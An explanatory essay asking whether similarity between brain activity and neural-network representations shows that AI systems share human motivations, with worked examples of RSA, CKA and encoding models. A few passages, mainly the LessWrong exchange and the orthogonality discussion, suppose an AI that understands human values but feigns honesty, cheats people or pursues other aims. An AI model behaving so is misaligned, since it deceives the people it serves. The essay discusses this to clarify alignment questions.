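# What similarity between brain and neural-network representations shows about shared motivation

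## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial neural networks are computer programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another, and they learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between units. Over the past decade or so, neuroscientists have found that a network's internal activity as it processes a photograph or sentence predicts part of the brain activity of a person who sees or hears the same thing. They usually show this with an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the network's internal activity. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes the rush of neuroscience research that followed, although nobody had built these systems to explain the brain.

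Some people think that if systems as different as brains and neural networks arrive at similar internal activity, they may be growing alike more generally, and artificial minds may come to want roughly what human minds want. Whether this is true matters because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns capable systems with aims that people do not share.

Few writers state the inference this plainly, but parts of it are easy to find. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, a Foom magazine article about one brain comparison, describes commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like" and treats this as relevant to both its abilities and its risks. Badr AlKhamissi, first author of the preprint behind the article, told the magazine that the similarity was probably still growing as models improved, but that researchers were not completely sure. Quintin Pope reaches a similar conclusion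 without using brain scans. According to one reader's summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope expects AI systems to occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, much as humans do, because they use fairly similar processes and learn mostly from text that people wrote.

*Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, reports the kind of finding that can tempt people to infer shared motivation. The study compared 630 networks (36 language models and 594 vision models) with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The better a network performed, the more closely its activity tended to match the brain's. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, the conference paper on the study, gives the correlation between performance and brain match as 0.89 for the language models and 0.53 for the vision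 models. These correlations measure how consistently better performance goes with a closer match across networks, not how close the match is.

The researchers call the pattern convergent evolution, after the way unrelated species evolve similar bodies under similar pressures. The comparison is a good one, and it also suggests the difficulty of inferring other shared traits from the similarity. A shark and a dolphin have much the same outline because both have to move fast through water, but the outline doesn't show which of them nurses its young.

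### Three claims

Talk of brain-like AI tends to run together three claims:

1. A network represents the world as people do, treating as similar the things that people treat as similar.
2. A network represents what people value, so that its activity carries information about what people find kind, unfair, delicious or disgraceful.
3. A network is motivated by what people value, so that it acts to bring those things about.

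Most of the brain comparisons are about whether networks represent the world as people do, and even there the match has limits. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports an fMRI study in which language models organised the meaning of sentences differently from people when the meaning depended on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". This difference matters because moral judgements often depend on who did what to whom. The match may also involve only a little of what is in the model. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Finn, 2026) recovered the whole linear fit between model and brain activity from a subspace with 1 to 3% of the model's dimensions.

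The claim that language models represent what people value is much easier to accept, and it hardly needs evidence from brain scans. To learn to continue human writing, a program has to keep track of what the writers praise and blame. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that early training on a vast amount of human text plausibly gives AI systems quite human-like representations, including some grasp of what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean. It adds that one can know what these words mean without being motivated by them.

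*Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues strongly for that qualification. It cites a chatbot that talks psychotic people out of taking their medication, and it compares AI with a human sociopath, whom no number of ethics lectures will reform. The chatbot case is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model might give terrible advice after failing to notice that the person is ill. The page makes a better comparison with people who study evolutionary biology, who learn what process shaped them and what it selected for but do not then devote their lives to donating to sperm and egg banks.

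This rests on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. *Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the idea with equally good drivers who steer to different destinations. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle. It implies that a system that understands kindness is not guaranteed to be kind, but it does not settle how often training on human material produces human-like motives in practice.

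Researchers have not settled how far similar representations lead to similar behaviour. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists this as an open question. In one result it reviews, models with either very high or very low similarity to humans learned new tasks well from a few examples, while models in between did worse. Motivation is harder to assess than performance on a task because it shows only in what a system does across many different circumstances.

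The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, uses it in the NeuroAI sense, for the idea that AI representations should converge towards those of biological intelligence. In AI safety, it means that a system pursues what its designers or users intend. A network can be well aligned with visual cortex in the NeuroAI sense and have no aims. "Representational similarity" is a safer term for what the brain studies measure, which is how similarly two systems' activity patterns relate the same set of stimuli to one another, or how well one system's patterns can be mapped onto the other's.

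### Five terms and a newspaper

Suppose a woman teaches her dog to bring the newspaper from the garden to the kitchen and gives it a biscuit each time.

A representation is a pattern of activity, in neurons or network units, that carries information about something. When a dog looks out at a newspaper on the grass, its visual system is in a different state than on a morning without one, and that difference carries the information that the newspaper has come. A woman who sees the newspaper from the kitchen window also has a representation of it.

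A training objective is the quantity that a learning process adjusts a system to improve. When someone teaches a dog to bring the newspaper to the kitchen, the objective is the share of mornings on which the newspaper gets there. The lessons change the dog so that this share goes up.

A goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about. Suppose a woman uses biscuits to train her dog to bring the newspaper to the kitchen. The dog's goal might be to get the newspaper there, but it is more likely to get a biscuit. She could test this by leaving the biscuit tin open on the back step. If the dog walks past the newspaper to the tin, then the training objective was newspaper delivery but the dog learned the goal of getting biscuits. Months of perfect deliveries would not have revealed this.

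Valuation is the tracking of how good the available options and outcomes are. For example, a dog may have to choose between chasing a cat and eating a biscuit. In people, valuation is carried out chiefly by what neuroscientists call the valuation circuitry, which includes the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, the striatum, deep inside it, and the neurons that release dopamine. Valuation is different from knowing what someone else values, though the two are easily confused. A woman who buys biscuits because she knows how much her dog likes them has a representation in her brain of their value to the dog, but she doesn't want to eat one herself.

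Motivation is what moves a system to act for an outcome, including how strongly and in which conditions. A dog that fetches the newspaper for a biscuit might run for it before breakfast, stroll after breakfast, and stay in its basket in heavy rain. A description of its motivation has to cover this whole pattern, as well as the fact that it wants biscuits. Motivational convergence between two systems therefore means agreement in the outcomes they pursue, the trade-offs they make, and how both change with circumstances. Two dogs that both fetch newspapers might still differ widely in these respects.

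The people who trained a language model can state its training objective exactly and record all of its internal activity. But they must infer any goals it has from its behavior and from experiments on that activity.

### What brain recordings measure

Most comparisons between brains and language models use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in a patch of brain work harder, nearby blood vessels respond within a few seconds and deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. Oxygen-rich blood disturbs a magnetic field less than oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner detects this difference as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The scanner measures the signal separately for each voxel, a small block of tissue typically a few millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. The signal peaks about five seconds after the event that caused it, when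 a reader is already about a dozen words further on. In *Large Language Models Converge on Brain-Like Word Representations*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) wanted one brain pattern per word, and where the recordings were too coarse for that, they blended the scans from a window of time around the word. A stronger BOLD signal shows that a region is more active, but does not by itself show whether the person likes what is happening, dreads it or is merely paying attention.

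Single-neuron recording gives a much finer picture of a much smaller area. Surgeons sometimes place thin electrodes inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures begin, and some of these patients agree to take part in experiments. The electrodes record the electrical spikes of individual cells to within a millisecond or so, but they reach perhaps dozens of cells at a time, in places chosen for medical reasons. Gubailovsky's Russian news report *LLM-Based Study Shows How Brain Cells Encode the Meaning of Words* describes an experiment of this type, in which researchers followed single cells in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, while people listened to recorded stories. The meaning of a word was encoded in patterns of many cells becoming active together, not in any single cell. So even at the level of single cells, a representation is usually a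 property of a group, much as it is in a neural network.

### How a language model is made

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they give it a huge amount of text, cut into words and pieces of words, and have it predict a piece it cannot see. GPT models predict the next piece, while BERT, an older model, predicts pieces that the developers have masked anywhere in the passage. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's connections to make the right answers slightly more probable. Each word produces internal activity in the model, a long list of numbers that researchers compare with brain recordings. After pretraining alone, the model will continue whatever kind of text it is given. Further training then turns it into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people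 will prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers that score well. In another, a program checks the model's answer to a math problem or runs the code it wrote, and the model receives a reward when the result is correct.

Many of the brain studies use models that have only been pretrained. Li and colleagues, for example, used BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, which were trained to fill in or continue text. Any resemblance to the brain they found was present before anyone had tried to shape the models' behavior with feedback or rewards.

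### The exchange on LessWrong

Li and colleagues fitted a mapping from people's fMRI patterns to the models' word representations, then tested it on words they had held back. They counted a success if the right word was among the ten nearest to the mapped brain pattern. With a vocabulary of 1,291 words, guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. In the paper's later version, *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), the best success rates were about 25%, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Li and colleagues had by then dropped "converge" and "brain-like" from the title, making it a more modest description of the result.

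A link to the paper started a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. One participant disliked the word "brain-like" altogether. They argued that a program that adds numbers the way children learn to at school is using a natural method, and that it would be odd to call the program human for that reason.

Some people think a future AI might end up with more or less random values. Another participant asked whether the result suggested that those values would stay within what human language and spatial thinking push towards. The respondent said the result need not limit the space of AI values. Read conservatively, it showed that humans and AIs share certain features, at least linguistic ones, and some or many of these were probably relevant to alignment. The questioner could not see how humans and AIs could share features without some limit on AI values.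 The respondent replied that an AI could represent human values without being motivated to pursue them, and that it might also have many representations that humans lack.

The reply succeeds as an objection to the inference. A system must be able to represent honesty in some way to aim at it, but it needs the same representation to feign honesty, or to pick out honest people and cheat them. Having the concept therefore does not determine which of these aims the system has.

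The questioner then fell back on the claim that the choice of values might still be random, with some values much more likely than others. In a separate LessWrong discussion, found in *All of Ilio's Comments + Replies*, Ilio made a similar argument and accused defenders of the orthogonality thesis of conflating two senses of "can": that a program with any given goal can exist, and that a real AI can pick its values at random. The respondent there did not dispute that designers who knew what they were doing would avoid building an AI with the wrong aims, but feared that the intended motivation would be harder to produce than the designers expected, and that they would end up with a system that understood human goals in detail and pursued something else.

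Ilio is right that the two senses differ. Because such a system is possible, shared representation does not imply shared motivation. But that possibility does not show how likely the system is, which depends on what training does to a model's goals. Comparing brain scans of people reading *Harry Potter* with models trained only to fill in text provides poor evidence of that effect either way.

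## How similarity between a brain and a network is measured

Most claims that a network resembles a brain come from either an encoding model or representational similarity analysis (RSA). In both methods, researchers give the brain and the network the same pictures, films or sentences. RSA then checks whether stimuli that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network.

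### Encoding models

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) provide a typical example in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. They used fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second video clips, and ran the same clips through 47 vision networks. A network processes its input in a series of layers, so they extracted activity at up to 15 depths, averaged it over the clip and compressed it to 5,919 numbers, or features. Each clip then had a list of network features and one number for the strength of each voxel's response.

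The next step is a regression, which finds a weight for each feature so that the weighted sum comes close to the voxel's response. There were 1,000 training clips and nearly six times as many features. With so many weights to adjust, ordinary regression can fit the training data perfectly even if the features are meaningless. Ridge regression limits this by adding a penalty for large weights. It chooses the weights w that minimise

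‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the voxel's responses, X is the table of network features with one row per clip, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Höfling and colleagues tried 19 values of λ, from a billionth to a billion, and kept the one that best predicted responses to clips left out of the fit.

They then used the weights to predict responses to 102 clips left out of the fitting. Encoding accuracy is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses, though Höfling and colleagues reported R², the share of the variation in measured responses that the predictions account for.

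Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a person's brain responds a little differently each time the same clip plays. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach on such noisy data. Researchers estimate it from the agreement between repeated recordings of one person, or between recordings of different people. Many then divide the raw correlation by the ceiling to get a normalised score, which is hard to interpret without those two numbers. A raw correlation of 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.50 gives a normalised score of 0.60, but so does a raw correlation of 0.06 with a ceiling of 0.10. In the second case, a small error in the estimated ceiling would change the score substantially.

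### Representational similarity analysis

No unit in a network corresponds to any particular voxel or neuron. An encoding model relates the two by fitting thousands of weights, which takes many stimuli. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a method that needs no fitting. It compares the brain's responses to different stimuli with one another, does the same for the network, and then compares the two sets of results.

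Suppose a woman in a scanner looks at photographs of a dog, a cat, a biscuit and a newspaper, and a network processes the same photographs. Real studies use hundreds of voxels and units or more, but four voxels and five units are enough to show the arithmetic. These are invented activity levels:

| Photograph | Four voxels | Five network units |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Cat | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 |
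| Biscuit | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 |
| Newspaper | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 |

A common measure of the dissimilarity between two patterns is 1 minus their correlation, which runs from 0 for patterns that rise and fall together to 2 for exact opposites. In the woman's brain, the dog and cat patterns have a correlation of 0.8 and so a dissimilarity of 0.2. The dog and biscuit patterns have a correlation of −0.6 and a dissimilarity of 1.6. Four photographs make six pairs:

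| Pair | Brain dissimilarity (rank) | Network dissimilarity (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 (1) | 0.1 (1) |
| Biscuit and newspaper | 0.6 (2) | 0.4 (2) |
| Cat and newspaper | 1.0 (3) | 1.6 (4) |
| Dog and newspaper | 1.4 (4) | 1.5 (3) |
| Dog and biscuit | 1.6 (5) | 1.9 (6) |
| Cat and biscuit | 1.8 (6) | 1.7 (5) |

Researchers usually arrange these numbers in a square grid called the representational dissimilarity matrix. The last step is to correlate the brain's column with the network's. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends correlating the ranks, because fMRI may distort the sizes of the differences between patterns. Four of the six pairs differ by one rank between the brain and the network, so the sum of the squared differences is 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.89. Correlating the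 raw dissimilarities gives 0.92.

RSA also has a noise ceiling. Nili and colleagues estimate its upper limit by correlating each person's matrix with the average matrix of the whole group, and its lower limit by correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. It also compares stimuli in pairs, but it uses dot products, which are larger for stronger patterns. If X and Y hold the two systems' activity, with each unit's average subtracted, then

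CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and for the four photographs it is 0.96. The same activity has now scored 0.89, 0.92 and 0.96, so a score means little until one knows which measure produced it.

### What a high score can miss

Each photograph can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating all the points together changes the units' responses but not the distances between the photographs. CKA gives the same score after the rotation, and so does RSA if it uses those distances.

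Ordinary regression is unaffected by a much wider range of changes. If a network's features are stretched, squashed and mixed in any reversible linear way, refitting the weights gives the same predictions. Ridge regression is affected by some of these changes because it penalizes large weights, and a feature that has shrunk needs a large weight. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear change gives the same score to every network with at least as many units as there are stimuli, as long as the stimuli produce linearly independent patterns.

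None of these measures accounts for how much a dimension of activity matters to behaviour. Suppose 40% of the variation in a woman's brain activity depends on whether a photograph shows an animal, and 2% on whether it shows something she would like to eat. A network can score well by matching only the animal distinction, even though the food distinction may determine what she does at a buffet. The usual form of RSA also discards the overall strength of a response. If hunger doubled her response to the biscuit in every voxel, that pattern's correlations with the other patterns would stay the same, and so would the whole matrix.

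Networks with nearly the same score can also differ in how they are organised inside. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and pushed the units of some of them to specialise in single digits. Both kinds of network were right about 98.5% of the time. The ordinary networks had an RSA score of 0.958 and the specialised ones 0.961, and both had a CKA score of 0.976. Yet the specialised networks recognised 28% of heavily blurred digits, while the ordinary ones recognised 32%. A measure of how the units were organised also differed clearly between the two kinds, at 0.96 against 0.50.

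A similarity measure can detect only the differences that the stimuli bring out. A person watching a clip of someone eating a biscuit can't obtain the biscuit and has nothing to decide. Most of the brain activity that goes with choosing, wanting and being rewarded is therefore missing from recordings of passive viewing or listening, or varies too little to affect the score. A network could match the brain throughout such an experiment and still differ from it completely when a reward was available.

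### How scores become inflated

A score can also be high for reasons that have little to do with shared representation, such as features that occur together in the stimuli. If every biscuit in a set of photographs sits on a plate, a network that responds only to plates will predict the activity of a brain region that responds only to biscuits. Photographs of biscuits without plates would reveal the difference. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) summarises related criticisms, including that simple features can account for more of the activity than complex ones and bias the scores.

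High dimensionality is another cause, because a network with many varied features gives a regression more predictors to combine. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) left two flexible measures out of its brain analysis because the combination of many voxels and relatively few stimuli had inflated the results. Researchers dispute how far the problem extends to well-run encoding studies. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) cites work on vision, hearing and navigation in which dimensionality largely failed to explain which networks predicted the brain well.

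Timing can inflate scores when people listen to a continuous story. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so scans taken two seconds apart look much alike, and the network's activity may also drift slowly as the story moves between topics. If researchers shuffle the scans before setting some aside for testing, nearly every test scan will have been taken within seconds of a training scan. Features that only identify the moment in the story will then predict the test scans well. Researchers can avoid this by holding back whole stories for testing. Slow drift can even produce correlations between unrelated things. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, mention a cautionary demonstration that neurons in the mouse brain correlate with the price of a cryptocurrency.

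Untrained networks usually score above chance too, because similar photographs tend to produce similar activity even when a network's connections are random. The useful figure for claims about learning is therefore the difference between a trained network's score and that of an untrained copy.

Researchers can also inflate a score by choosing the best layer after seeing the results. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) uses the highest score across all layers as the model's score, which is common practice. Because each layer's score is noisy, the highest one tends to be too high, especially in models with more layers. Höfling and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer on the training clips and reporting its score on the test clips.

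Nili and colleagues call explaining part of the variation in brain activity "a very low bar", because many things can produce some match. They recommend comparing several models and checking how far the best one falls short of the noise ceiling.

### Does prediction show a shared mechanism?

Guest and Martin think there is a more basic problem than inflated scores. They argue that much of the field assumes, often without saying so, that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do, and then concludes that a particular model does what humans do because it correlates with the data.

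The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone would accept the first premise if asked. Scientists have reason to believe the reverse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. That premise and a correlation together imply nothing about the model, so drawing the conclusion from them commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

They illustrate the point with two clocks that have identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but opening the microchip clock would not show how the gears in the other one work. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" to mean that very different mechanisms can do the same job.

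Guest and Martin also find that researchers treat failures inconsistently. If correlation with human data showed that a network sees as people do, then a network that plainly doesn't see that way should count against the premise. Some networks, for example, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes that no person would notice. Researchers usually keep the inference and propose improving the network.

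Scientists seldom prove hypotheses by deduction. They rely on evidence, which supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose 90% of networks that share the brain's mechanism would reach a certain similarity score, and 80% of networks with other mechanisms would too. Someone who began with even odds should be 53% confident that a network with that score shares the mechanism. If only 10% of the others would reach it, the figure would be 90%. Several tests can therefore provide strong evidence that a network shares the brain's mechanism, if a network with a different mechanism would probably fail at least some of them.

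Guest and Martin anticipate part of this reply. They accept that saying a match "may" indicate a shared mechanism is a probabilistic claim, but insist that its premises must still be true. They add that inference to the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and that the field may not have any yet.

A correlation between a network's representations and brain activity does not establish a shared mechanism. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* gives the example of someone who sees that a model trained to predict upcoming words also predicts brain activity well, and concludes that the brain predicts upcoming words too. The correlation can still be evidence for a shared mechanism, but it is weaker evidence if other mechanisms easily produce the same score, and results with untrained networks suggest that other mechanisms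 often score fairly well. An inference to shared motivation also needs the premise that systems with similar mechanisms for seeing or understanding language want similar things, and encoding scores provide no evidence for that premise.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A machine passes Alan Turing's test if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Feather and colleagues propose a similar standard for models of the brain. A model should behave like a person or animal, and its internal activity should differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

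To run the internal part of the test, researchers choose a measure, such as RSA or encoding accuracy, and correct it for noise. They calculate the distance between every pair of individuals and between the model and each individual. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

By this standard, some models do well. Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of the agreement between individuals, both in monkey inferior temporal cortex, which supports object recognition, and in human fMRI responses to natural images. Models of hearing and language still fall short, and the gap is large in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex.

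A model can also pass because the data are poor. With few animals and noisy recordings, a statistical test will often miss a real difference. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this, but they blame the datasets and see it as a reason to collect better ones. They think researchers can only rule models out, never show that one is correct, and should therefore use many measures. We would learn little about motivation even from an ideal pass, because the benchmark is the similarity between one person's brain and another's, and people whose visual cortex works in much the same way want very different things.

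### When measures give different answers

Höfling and colleagues compared their networks with this person-to-person benchmark, and the outcome depended on the measure. On encoding accuracy, the best networks equalled or beat the match between people in almost all the visual regions studied. On RSA they did not, although the networks, people and clips were the same. Networks with quite different training also scored about equally well, including one trained on video and another trained to match images with captions.

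Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Each region of the visual cortex has a characteristic pattern of similarity to the other regions, and this pattern varies little from person to person. A network layer that really resembled a region should show the same pattern, but layers in even the top-ranked networks often did not.

Wu and colleagues used 35 vision networks to test how well each measure separated networks with the same design and type of training from the rest. In units of the spread within the groups, RSA scored 3.95, CKA 3.91, and linear prediction, the kind of mapping an encoding model uses, 2.09. A flexible mapping can make rather different networks look alike. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) reports a similar pattern but notes that this kind of test has a weakness, because it assumes that different families of networks should look different when they may sometimes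 have converged.

But a stricter measure is not always better. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose mapping models to brains with the strictest set of functions that still maps one animal's brain accurately onto another's. They tested candidates on copies of a network that differed only in their random starting points and the order of training data. Matching individual units across copies, a very strict method, was worse than linear regression both at predicting one copy from another and at telling the layers apart. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the same kind of matching did better than linear prediction.

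Feather and colleagues say that different measures generally give the same broad trends, such as which kinds of training and design bring networks closer to the brain. Soni and colleagues, in work cited by *Contravariance Theory* (2026), conclude that findings about brains and networks "depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure". Both could be right if the measures give similar results for large differences between models and different results for small ones. Shen and colleagues describe a broad trend they call convergent evolution, in which better networks match the brain more closely, but even this trend does not hold for every kind of comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe work in which networks that were better at recognising objects were often worse at matching people's judgements of which things are alike.

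## How two systems can share a representation and want opposite things

Different measures can give different scores for how similar a brain and a network are. But even if every measure gave a perfect score, the two systems could still want opposite things, as a small example shows.

Vera and Otto are neighbours who represent an evening by two features, music and company. Evening A has music but no company, evening B has company but no music, and evening C has both. Each neighbour scores an evening s by the rule

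r(s) = w · f(s)

where f(s) is the list of features and w is a list of weights. To get the score, multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. Vera likes music and company, while Otto dislikes both.

| Evening | Features (music, company) | Vera's score, with weights (2, 1) | Otto's score, with weights (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | −3 |

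Vera likes C best, then A, then B, and Otto's order is the reverse, yet they represent the three evenings identically. RSA on the distances between evenings would give a score of 1, as would CKA, and an encoding model could predict one neighbour's features perfectly from the other's. The neighbours differ only in the readout, the part of a system that turns a representation into a judgement or an action.

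The features so far contain nothing about what either neighbour likes, but the representations would still match if they did. If each brain also represents its owner's score as a third feature, Vera's evenings become (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3), and Otto's become (1, 0, −2), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −3). The distance between A and B is √3 for both neighbours, because squaring the differences removes their sign. The other two distances match as well. RSA on distances and CKA would still give perfect scores, and an encoding model would learn a negative weight for the third feature.

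*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA compares the best linear readouts of the same quantity, such as how loud each evening is, from two systems' activity. The score is a normalised average of how well these readouts agree across a wide range of quantities. A high score therefore means that much the same information is easy to extract from both systems. It does not show which quantity either system uses to choose its actions. For a quantity z, the agreement is zᵀK_XK_Yz, where K_X and K_Y describe how similarly each system responds to each pair of stimuli. This value is the same for z and −z, so Vera's scores and Otto's count equally.

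Researchers can also test similarity by stitching, which means connecting the early layers of one network to the readout of another. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if two representations carry exactly the same information about the input, an ideal readout could do any task equally well from either, though the systems' actual readouts need not give the same outputs. Otto's two original features, stitched to Vera's readout, would produce Vera's preferences, and Vera's features, stitched to Otto's readout, would produce Otto's. Stitching would therefore work perfectly in both directions even though the neighbours would never agree on how to spend an evening.

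### Separating what will happen from how good it is

People often choose an action for what it leads to later, so the argument also has to cover predictions. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for agents whose rewards change while their environment stays the same. An agent's successor features are the features it expects to meet from now on, added up with later ones counting for less:

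ψ = E[f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …]

E means the expected amount, and γ is a number below 1 that shrinks later terms. The value of an action, the total future reward expected from it, is ψ · w. ψ contains all the predictions, and w determines how good the predicted outcomes are. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal that finds food and water more or less desirable as its hunger and thirst change. Its weights change, but it does not have to relearn where the food and water are.

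Suppose Vera plays records tonight (evening A), and the man upstairs hears them and invites her to a party tomorrow (evening C). If she accepts and γ is 0.9, her successor features are (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 1) = (1.9, 0.9). The two evenings are worth 4.7 to Vera and would be worth −4.7 to Otto.

But Otto would not go to the party. If he played records tonight and sat in silence tomorrow, his successor features would be (1, 0), with a value of −2. Successor features depend on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the policy depends on what the agent wants. Two agents with the same features and the same knowledge of the world can therefore make different predictions about their own futures. Anyone who could record those predictions would learn something about the agents' goals.

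Barreto and colleagues point out that the linear rule r = w · f can represent any reward, since one of the features could be the reward itself. How neatly predictions and preferences separate therefore depends on the system's features.

Some evidence suggests that people also separate what an option offers from how much they want it. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, had 38 people play a game in an fMRI scanner. On each turn they saw the prices of three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities, each with its own stock of gems. One city had 120, 50 and 110 of the three kinds, and another had 60, 200 and 20. At prices of $1, −$1 and $0, the first city earned $70 and the second lost $140. At prices of −$1, $1 and $0, the first lost $70 and the second earned $140. Changing only the prices reversed the ranking of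 all four cities.

The players first learned which two cities were best at a set of training prices. The prices then changed so that one of the other cities paid most. On 69% of these turns, players still chose one of the two cities that had been best in training, and when they did, they picked the better of the two at the new prices 93% of the time. They seem to have applied the new prices to the gems they remembered, but mostly for the cities that had paid well in training. Their earlier goals still affected which predictions they used.

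### When a network's representation reflects its task

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how closely a network's task determines its representation. It studies linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. An input x passes through one set of weights, W₁, to produce the hidden-layer activity W₁x. A second set, W₂, turns this activity into the output, W₂W₁x.

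For any reversible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but not the output, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. In a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that gave the right answers while the hidden representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant. They also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activity to look like a picture of two elephants without changing the label the network gave to any training image.

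Conversely, changing only a network's readout can give it a new function without changing its representation. This is consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's claim that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, because they mean that the same tasks are possible from both representations. Braun and colleagues instead mean that the two networks actually produce the same outputs. Actual outputs matter more for a question about motivation, since a system acts through the readout it has.

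Braun and colleagues then identified two kinds of solution in which the training data alone do determine the similarities between hidden representations. In one, the network's weights are as small as possible overall. In the other, the hidden activity and the readout weights are as small as possible together.

Braun and colleagues found that noise in a network's weights pushes it towards solutions in which the representation reflects the task, because large activity and large readout weights magnify the noise's effects. Pressure to do well on new data or to cope with noisy inputs did not have this effect. Real synapses vary in strength from moment to moment, and the usual ways of training networks may favour small weights, so brains and artificial networks could both be under this kind of pressure. Similar representations would then be some evidence of similar tasks. But Braun and colleagues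 warn against assuming this without a specific reason, because in their simulations, how well one network's representations linearly predicted another's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks did the same thing.

Even under these favourable conditions, the representation does not show the direction of a preference. If a network with the smallest hidden activity and readout weights can match its target outputs Y exactly, the formula for its similarity matrix reduces to (YᵀY)^½. A network trained to give Vera's scores has Y = (2, 1, 3), and one trained to give Otto's has Y = (−2, −1, −3). Every entry of YᵀY is the product of two scores, such as 2 × 1 or (−2) × (−1), so the minus signs cancel and the two networks have the same similarity matrix.

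Suppose a third neighbour, Ida, likes company and is indifferent to music. Her weights are (0, 1) and her scores are 0, 1 and 1. A network trained on these scores would represent B and C identically, and its similarity matrix would differ from Vera's. The matrix can therefore show whether someone cares about music, but not whether they love it or hate it.

### What goals leave behind

Vera and Otto start with the same features, but real systems have to learn theirs, and they tend to learn the ones that help them achieve their goals. If goals shape features this way, similar features could be evidence of similar goals. This is the best reply to the argument so far, and several experiments support it.

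In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* (Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021), 33 people had to learn which fruit each Pac-Man-like character preferred. The characters differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe orientation, but only two of these features mattered in any round. People could learn all eight combinations, or ignore the irrelevant feature and learn four. Most began with something like the eight-way strategy and ended with the four-way one. When they expected more reward, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, part of the brain's valuation circuitry, was more active and more strongly coupled with visual cortex.

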